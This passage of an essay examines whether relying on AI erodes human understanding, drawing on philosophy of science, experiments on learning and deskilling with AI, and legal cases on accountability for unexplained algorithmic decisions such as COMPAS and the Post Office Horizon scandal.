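Bird and Dellsén are also closer on explanation than they first appear. Bird says that understanding why something happened means knowing the causes, processes or laws that brought it about. An archive that lists cures but not mechanisms therefore lacks some knowledge, and he can count finding the mechanisms as further progress. The two disagree more clearly if the oracle also supplies the mechanisms in a form that people can believe but not follow. On Bird's account, science would then have gained the missing knowledge, but on Dellsén's it would have gained very little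 until someone could use the mechanism to work out what would happen in a different case.

### Three reasons to want understanding

Deciding what to call progress doesn't show why anyone should care about it. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to value understanding:

- It is an achievement worth having for its own sake, over and above the knowledge it brings.
- It helps a community to foresee failures, find their causes and put them right, including when a system it depends on goes wrong.
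- It lets a society decide its own course, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

The first reason still holds if the oracle is perfect, because it does not depend on the answers being unreliable. The reception of the Riemann proof suggests that many people accept something like it. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre to hear about the proof after Lean had already removed any serious doubt about the theorem. Some of them presumably wanted techniques for their own research, but it is hard to believe that was all they wanted.

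It is less clear how much understanding the first reason calls for. Nobody misses having an explanation for the position of every grain of sand on a beach. And in most areas of science, most people already live without this benefit, because a few specialists understand the results and everyone else takes their word for them.

### Two laboratories and a resistant strain

An example makes the second reason easier to test. Suppose that laboratories in Oslo and Porto make the same antibiotic, which cures nearly everyone who has a certain lung infection. Researchers in Porto found it by testing thousands of compounds and know from good trials that it is safe and effective. Researchers in Oslo also know that it blocks an enzyme the bacterium needs to build its cell wall. For several years, patients recover equally often whichever laboratory made their pills.

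Then some patients stop responding to the drug. Porto can confirm that the bacteria survive it, try higher doses and go back to testing compounds. This may well work, but Porto has little to guide its search beyond how closely a new compound resembles the old one.

Oslo can start with a list of possible causes. The enzyme may have changed shape so that the drug no longer fits, or the bacteria may be destroying the drug or pumping it out. Oslo can read the enzyme's gene to look for a change, check whether the drug disappears from a dish of bacteria, and measure how much stays inside the cells.

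The cause of the resistance matters because each cause needs a different solution. If the enzyme has changed, chemists can try to redesign the drug to fit it, and Oslo can warn doctors that other drugs binding to the same part of the enzyme may also fail. If the bacteria are destroying the drug, a second compound may protect it, which is why doctors give clavulanic acid with amoxicillin.

Oslo could even have made resistance less likely from the start. Suppose one bacterium in ten million has a mutation that defeats the drug. A patient with a billion bacteria then has about 100 resistant ones, which can multiply after the rest die. Suppose doctors add a second drug that attacks something else, and one bacterium in ten million resists that drug. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both drugs, and only about one patient in 100,000 has such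 a bacterium. Porto could also add a second drug. But without knowing how either drug works, it might choose one that blocks the same enzyme, and a single mutation could defeat both.

### What changes if Porto has the oracle

With a perfect oracle, Porto can ask for a drug that kills the resistant strain, and it may get one before Oslo has finished its tests. If Porto had asked at the beginning how to prevent resistance, it would have learned which second drug to add. The oracle therefore removes most of Oslo's practical advantage. Heidari and Mohseni accept something close to this when they write that if people had verifiably solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims we intend), the second reason for understanding would matter less, while the other two would matter just as much.

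The second reason still partly holds. The oracle was right when Porto first asked whether the drug worked, but then the bacteria changed. Porto had to notice the change and ask again, whereas Oslo had reason to look for resistance before any patient fell ill with it. Porto could partly get around this by regularly asking the oracle what it should worry about. But if it lost access to the oracle, it would have to go back to testing compounds, while Oslo could continue its research.

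People could also have a perfect oracle without good reason to trust it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that people can't confirm that it is perfect with a check that depends entirely on the oracle itself. Until there is another way to confirm a system's reliability and aims, checking it requires humans who understand the subject.

In the thought experiment, Porto could also ask the oracle what the drug binds to, what the enzyme does, and what would happen if the enzyme changed. If it kept asking, it might end up understanding the drug as well as Oslo does. An oracle that answers any question would be very useful for learning why things happen, at least where the explanation is simple enough for people to follow. So in many cases people would lose understanding only if they stopped asking for explanations.

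### Who decides what to do with the answers

The third reason is self-determination, and it applies even if nobody makes a mistake. Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI that understands human values perfectly and could choose our research questions for us. They compare it to a system that can predict an election result with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think people must also decide for themselves which research questions matter and what the findings mean for them, even if an AI could predict their decisions.

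This is a good argument for keeping humans in charge of decisions, but not obviously for understanding how drugs work. Heidari and Mohseni use the first two reasons to support their demand for human understanding, and the third to support a separate demand for human direction.

Suppose the oracle correctly reports that the lung drug will keep working 20 years longer if farmers stop giving it to animals. To decide whether this is worth higher meat prices, voters need to know what each choice would lead to, but not the shape of an enzyme. Some understanding of the biology would still help. Someone who knows that low doses tend to kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones could ask whether banning only low doses would be enough. People who know only the recommendation can accept or reject it, but they will find it harder to think of a third option.

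So the third reason still holds even if an oracle's answers are always right, but it is a reason for many people to have a fairly modest understanding of the options and their consequences. It is a much weaker reason for the detailed understanding that specialists have.

### When control outruns understanding

People in the real world may be moving towards Porto's position. According to Heidari and Mohseni, Evans and Duede observe in *After Science* (2025) that AI lets people control nature faster than they come to understand it. Porto controls the infection in that it can reliably make patients better, but it doesn't understand what it is doing. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society in this position can't recognise or correct its own mistakes, and gradually gives up control to the systems it relies on.

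The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) says in *Intellectual Debt* that people take on this kind of debt when they accept answers that work without independently trying to find the theory behind them. Medicine has long relied on such answers. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain thinks taking on the debt can be sensible, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He expects the debt to become more dangerous as machine learning extends this way of finding answers to many other fields.

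Zittrain warns that an unexplained system may fail in unusual situations. MIT students changed a photo of a cat in ways that people couldn't see, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with very high confidence. A perfect oracle would never make this mistake. Zittrain's point about how systems interact is harder to dismiss, because answers that are each right can still cause trouble together.

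His example is a book about flies that two sellers listed on Amazon in 2011 for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one seller set its price each day at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. The cheaper seller presumably wanted to undercut its rival slightly. The more expensive seller probably didn't have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered it. Each rule made sense by itself, but because the percentages multiply, each full round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. At one round a day, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks.

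Eisen could work this out because the pricing rules were simple. If both sellers had used neural networks instead, he might have seen only that both prices were rising. Zittrain adds that this kind of debt can build up between systems that nobody has deliberately connected. No single owner is then responsible for finding out what is happening.

Suppose a perfect oracle has said that each of 20 drugs is safe when taken alone. The drugs form 190 possible pairs, and more than a million combinations of two or more. The oracle could say whether any particular combination is safe, or list all the dangerous ones, if someone thought to ask. A pharmacist who knows that two of the drugs both slow the heart has a reason to ask about that pair before anyone takes it.

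Zittrain also worries about who will explain the answers. Companies have much of the data and may be satisfied with answers alone, and public funding may also move towards research that produces answers. He proposes keeping a kind of balance sheet of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones to explain first.

The comparison with debt fails in one respect, because a borrower can in principle repay a loan, but there may be no theory to find. Zittrain draws on the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some natural phenomena may follow patterns that computers can predict but no simple formula can express. If so, people who use a machine's predictions for such phenomena lose no understanding, because none was available. They still cannot tell in advance when the predictions will stop working.

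### The lives lost by waiting

The most serious objection to insisting on understanding is that people die while scientists look for explanations. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, it seems wrong to delay the cure so that humans can follow the work. Individuals may study whatever they like, but funders have to justify paying for slower science.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that using a treatment and understanding it are separate steps. Porto can give patients its antibiotic as soon as the trials succeed and look for the mechanism afterwards, much as London recommends for medicine in general. This answers the objection for existing treatments. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that when people use what nobody understands, they give up some of their ability to foresee and correct the consequences. They concede that in an extreme emergency people may rightly put speed first, even in how they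 do the research.

These replies don't remove all of the harm, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, because researchers who are explaining an old cure are not looking for a new one. If a disease kills 60,000 people a year, and moving researchers to explanatory work delays a cure by six months, 30,000 more people would die.

Heidari and Mohseni say that their three reasons justify such losses, but they don't explain how to weigh understanding against lives. The second reason can itself be measured in lives. If Oslo's knowledge of the enzyme prevents a resistant epidemic that would have killed 50,000 people, the research was worth the delay. But a perfect oracle weakens this reason more than the others. It doesn't reduce the value of understanding for its own sake, but few people would let 30,000 others die for that. So explanatory research that delays cures becomes harder to defend as AI becomes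 more reliable.

### Losses that science has already absorbed

Another objection is that scientists have always lost understanding and managed well enough. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. People who object to AI may simply be attached to the way they were trained.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding is a matter of degree and that nobody has to understand everything, but they see two differences between AI and earlier tools. First, AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. When physicists stopped building their own instruments, the instrument makers usually understood them and could still answer questions. Second, AI can now do the whole cycle of research, including the checking and criticism through which people would otherwise notice a mistake.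 Earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the result.

People have sometimes stopped understanding even systems that they wrote themselves. Zittrain describes a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 that left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The problem went on for days while the bank looked for the cause. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach.

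This weakens Heidari and Mohseni's claim that AI is a new kind of threat, but it supports their view that such losses matter. Old banking software is also easier to explain than a neural network. Someone wrote it line by line for reasons they could have given, so a retired programmer may still be able to explain it. Nobody wrote a neural network's parameters that way, so there may be no one who can explain them.

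### Could AI systems do the understanding for us?

Heidari and Mohseni also consider whether the understanding has to be human. If AI systems can explain scientific claims, criticise them and apply them to new cases, perhaps they belong to the scientific community, and their understanding is part of the community's. Most people will never follow general relativity and are content that physicists do, so it may not matter much to them if the expert is a machine.

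Heidari and Mohseni reply that science exists to serve human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. If an AI system understood the world and no human did, people would have control without understanding, just as they would with the oracle. Heidari and Mohseni also say that current AI systems can't answer for their claims as scientists do, but they accept that future systems might be able to, and that it would then be hard to exclude them from the community.

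The first part of this reply, that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it, comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Someone who thinks machines could understand things on our behalf will not accept it. A patient benefits when her doctor understands her illness, even if she never does. If an AI system understood it equally well and reliably acted for her good, she would seem to benefit in the same way.

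Jeannot warns that if theories become opaque, people may over time come to need AI to explain them as well as to produce them, with no obvious way out. Specialists who still understand a subject can question an AI system's account of it and teach others to do the same. Once no such specialists remain, new students have only the system's explanation, and nobody can judge whether it is any good.

A system that was always right and always available would make this dependence harmless in practice, but people still could not stop using it without losing the knowledge it provides. They could avoid this by continuing to learn from the system, but only if enough of them keep the skills needed to follow its explanations.

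## What happens to people's own understanding when they work with AI?

Whether people keep the skills to follow an AI system's explanations depends partly on how working with AI affects them, and researchers have begun to measure this effect. Most of their experiments test what people can do once they no longer have the AI. Some also measure how well people can judge what they have learned, which is often hard even without AI.

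### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked, answered a question that required them to understand it, and read an expert's account before rating themselves again.

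People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. This is probably because people notice at once when they have forgotten a capital, but can use a zip every day without finding out what they don't know about it. Researchers have since found the same overestimation in children and experts.

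AI might strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. These are reasons to expect AI to have this effect, but tests are needed to show whether it does.

### Four roles for AI in science

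Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply this idea to scientists. They examined what researchers hope AI will do for them and found four roles:

- An Oracle reads and summarises the scientific literature and suggests hypotheses. It is a much humbler thing than the perfect oracle in Heidari and Mohseni's thought experiment.
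- A Surrogate supplies data that are hard or expensive to collect, for example by answering a survey in place of human volunteers.
- A Quant analyses datasets that are too large or complicated for people.
- An Arbiter reviews papers and predicts which results other laboratories will be able to replicate.

Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who trust AI in these roles may develop three illusions. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil found. The second is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can help them test. For instance, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with a chatbot can study what people say about pain but not how they move when something hurts. The third is the illusion of objectivity, in which scientists think that a tool has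 no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

Messeri and Crockett base this argument on earlier research about how people trust experts and machines. They did not test whether scientists who use AI have these illusions. They also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because it comes from people's trust in them. If they are right, researchers should look for evidence by studying the people who use AI, as several experiments have done with students and programmers.

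### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. A random half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

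The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

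The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
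| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write their code, like the four who delegated everything, but then asked it questions until they understood the code.

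These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable from the start. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges in its summary of the study that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. The random assignment does show that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, at least on a quiz taken minutes later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write whole programs, because their users don't have to think about what to ask.

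### A tutor that gives hints

Software design may influence whether people ask for answers or explanations. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, another used a version with teachers' input that was meant to give hints instead of solutions, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

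Students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. They then took an exam on the same material without the chatbot and did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used the chatbot as a crutch.

Students with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice, but according to Knowledge at Wharton, they scored about the same on the exam as those who had never had AI. So the safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the students showed no visible gain in what they could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both AI groups above the group without AI, because those scores measured the student and the software together.

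### When people learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that using AI improves what people can later do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use ordinary AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, and about two thirds of that group did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

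Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. This is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. They were also more likely to break the rules during the test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the gain. But about a week later, with no AI or notes, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a new set of questions.

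They had spent as long on the work as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Students with the lowest grades gained very little, so AI may widen the gap between weaker and stronger students.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the estimates varied widely. For example, an AI tutor based on a course's textbook raised exam scores by 0.34, while Bastani and colleagues' ordinary chatbot lowered them by 0.19.

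### What separates the gains from the losses

The most likely explanation for these differences is that people learn from work they do themselves. A student still has to follow the reasoning when asking an AI system why a step is valid, but not when copying its answer. Contractor and Reyes found that the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for learners, and the gains from designs where it coached them.

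Their own students had an ordinary chatbot and could have copied from it. The researchers had an AI model classify the students' conversations. About half of the AI users had used it to help them work, mostly by explaining things, and about a third had it do the work. This third wrote much better essays while they had AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. Students who had used AI for help still had higher test scores after that week, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong.

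Again, students chose how to use AI, so the comparison between these two kinds of user is correlational. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found the same limitation throughout the research. Some researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI, and a few have also randomly assigned which kind, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two tutors. But none of the experiments Fan reviewed randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. She therefore considers the explanation strong but not yet established.

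More effort doesn't always help either. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got direct suggestions were far more likely to revise their work than those who got only questions to reflect on. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. A tutor that doesn't give answers can therefore leave a novice stuck, although a bare answer may not teach them much either.

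Incentives may matter too. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and encouraged them to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers, and the students used nearly all of the available time. As Contractor and Reyes point out, if people learn more per minute with AI but also finish sooner, the overall effect on their learning depends on what they do with the time they save. This is a good reason not to expect the same gains from ordinary homework.

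Data from everyday use give some support to this concern. Fan reports on a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. The data are observational, and other things changed over the same period, but the difference between the two kinds of test is hard to explain without AI.

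### Can people tell what they have learned?

People who realize they have learned less with AI can go back and study, but Messeri and Crockett warn that people may not notice. *Knowledge at Wharton* reports that in the Turkish experiment, students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with a researcher's grades. The study randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. Participants used their assigned chatbot to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question.

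After learning the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the question. People whose version included self-explanations, written as if by a more knowledgeable future self, rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but averaged 2.36 on the question, though this difference in grades could be due to chance. On the puzzle, people who received guided hints clearly did better than users of the standard chatbot, who again had the lowest grades.

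Everyone in this study used AI, so it can't show whether the standard chatbot made people overconfident or merely failed to correct them. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their own understanding without using a chatbot. Researchers need a comparison group that works without AI to measure what AI adds.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduates' self-assessments with their scores on tests taken without help, after they had studied statistics with a guided AI system, with unrestricted AI, or with no AI. On the fourth topic, students without AI overestimated their scores by about 17 points, those with unrestricted AI underestimated theirs by about 14, and those with guided AI were off by one. On the second and third topics, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

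The programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study also seem to have had some idea of what they had missed, because they reported learning less than those without it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, by contrast, students with AI scored higher on the test but rated their knowledge no higher than the other students did.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people gained about 3 points from AI but overestimated their performance by about 4. They were judging their work with AI, not what they could do without it. The evidence that people misjudge themselves is much stronger than the evidence that AI makes the misjudgement worse. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests a simple precaution, trying to explain an answer before deciding that one understands it.

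### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Experienced professionals might lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in trials they have helped doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

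Before the centres had AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648 patients). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not be the cause. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and adenomas are more common in older people. But more of them were men, who have adenomas more often than women. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation and other changes over time could still be responsible.

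A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
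|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they learned nothing lasting from it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that these doctors were better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout, even while they had AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

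The two studies reached different conclusions, but a modest loss of skill would fit the data from both. The Polish data are compatible with a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase. Doctors early in their careers usually improve with practice, so unchanged results in that group might hide some loss of skill.

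A doctor could get worse at spotting growths without getting worse at explaining why they are dangerous, or the reverse, but the two abilities are connected. Heidari and Mohseni describe three dimensions of understanding: explaining claims, challenging them, and being able, as a community, to keep exercising skills without wholly depending on a particular AI system. They think people can often still explain results that AI produced, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to erode the other two.

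### A community with more papers and fewer topics

A research community could lose understanding even if none of its members did, because understanding also depends on which questions people ask. Messeri and Crockett worry about scientific monocultures, in which one way of doing research crowds out the others. If AI is best at quantitative prediction, scientists may drift towards questions that call for prediction and neglect other kinds.

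Heidari and Mohseni cite research suggesting that AI increases scientific output while narrowing the range of topics studied. To see how both can happen, suppose that 100 scientists are spread evenly over 50 topics and each writes one paper a year. Ten of the topics have enough data for AI to be useful, and scientists working on those can now write three papers a year. If 40 scientists move to those ten topics from the others, the field's output rises from 100 papers a year to 220, but up to 20 topics lose both of their researchers.

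Each of the 40 made a sensible choice and published more papers as a result. Someone who counted the papers would think the field was exploring more than ever, which is the illusion of exploratory breadth. But the field would be less able to answer questions about the abandoned topics, and researchers might not notice until they needed those answers.

Real publication records can reveal a pattern like this, but they can't easily show that AI caused it. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and ambitious ones may adopt it sooner and would have published more anyway. A topic with plentiful data may attract both AI use and more researchers. A narrower range of topics is also not always a loss, because scientists sometimes abandon a topic that turns out to lead nowhere.

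Experiments on whether AI makes people's work more alike have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes compared their students' essays and found them no more similar when students could use AI. They contrast this with studies of brainstorming and story-writing, in which AI made the collective output less diverse. They suggest that people who ask AI for ideas may converge on the ones it commonly proposes. If that is right, the risk to science is greatest when researchers ask AI what to study. The essay experiment can't test this, because the students couldn't choose their topic.

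Researchers know even less about how AI affects a community's skills over time. Fan points out that the largest datasets, with millions of conversations, mostly record skilled people using abilities they already have. They do not show what those people could do without AI. Suppose the senior members of a laboratory learned to analyse data before AI, and their students have always left it to an AI system. The laboratory could publish excellent work for years while the seniors caught the system's mistakes. Readers could not tell from its publications how little the students could do alone, and the laboratory itself might find out only after the seniors had retired.

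## Who can be held to account for a decision that nobody can explain?

Scientists can decline to build on an unexplained result they distrust. People can rarely disregard what a court, public agency, lender or hospital decides about them, but they can ask the institution to account for its decision. In a widely used definition from 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The person who acted must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. What matters most to the person affected is usually that somebody can correct a wrong decision.

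Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a neural network's score. The loan officer can say that the score was low, but not why. The applicant has nothing to dispute except the score, and a manager who suspects a mistake doesn't know where to look for it. A court could still order the bank to pay compensation, so someone can be liable for a decision even if nobody can explain it.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

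People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this becomes unfair when a machine learns, because its maker and operator can no longer predict its behaviour even in principle. He thought society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

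Matthias's gap looks narrower if we separate blame for an outcome from responsibility for choosing the machine. A dog's owner can't predict exactly what the dog will do, but can still be at fault for letting it off the lead near a playground. Similarly, a hospital that installs a network has to be able to explain how it tested the network and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, as it often does with defective products. But neither approach gives a patient a reason for the particular output that harmed her, so that part of the gap remains.

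Such gaps have other causes besides learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that when many people and machines share a task, an outcome is hard to trace to any one of them.

In practice, people often find someone to blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that blame could fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. An Observer column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

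In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

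Vasquez did something wrong, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works and stepping in within seconds when it fails, which people do badly. She was prosecuted for her inattention, while nobody at Uber was prosecuted for the system's design.

### Scores that people could not check

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, had classed him as high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that sells COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the program calculated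 it from his answers.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information that went into his COMPAS score, since it came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. But the court ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and it required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that the method is secret.

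Checking the inputs is useful, but it isn't enough. The law professor Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after COMPAS gave him a high score. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show that the mistake had mattered, because he didn't know how much weight the program gave to that answer. The Wisconsin warnings have a similar weakness, because they give a judge reason to be cautious but no way to find out whether a particular score is unreliable.

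Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district rated them with a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used these value-added scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its code secret, so even the district could not check a score. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change their colleagues' scores.

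In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial, because teachers who could lose their jobs over scores they can't verify may have been denied due process. He objected that nobody outside SAS could tell whether the scores were right, though he did not find that any were wrong. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not verify.

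The two courts considered different uses of a score. The Wisconsin court treated it as one factor among several, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of hers. The teachers also wanted a way to check their scores, which is less than an explanation. If SAS had let an expert repeat the calculation, a teacher could have had her score verified and still not have known what to do differently in the classroom.

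### Ordinary software that courts believed

The Horizon scandal in Britain arose from an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office and that sub-postmasters used to run their branches. The system involved neither machine learning nor a secret formula. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as a real loss and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster. According to the Law Society Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs had produced illusory gains and losses, and that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

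English law had once been more demanding about such evidence. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly and had not been used improperly. The Law Commission recommended repealing this in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts went back to a common law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

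It was hard for sub-postmasters to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, because they saw only a shortfall on a screen, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown a bug. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. It also found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew. That failure therefore contributed to the convictions along with the presumption, which made it much more harmful.

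Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the presumption to mechanical instruments that courts had come to regard as generally trustworthy. He points out that computer scientists do not accept this presumption for software.

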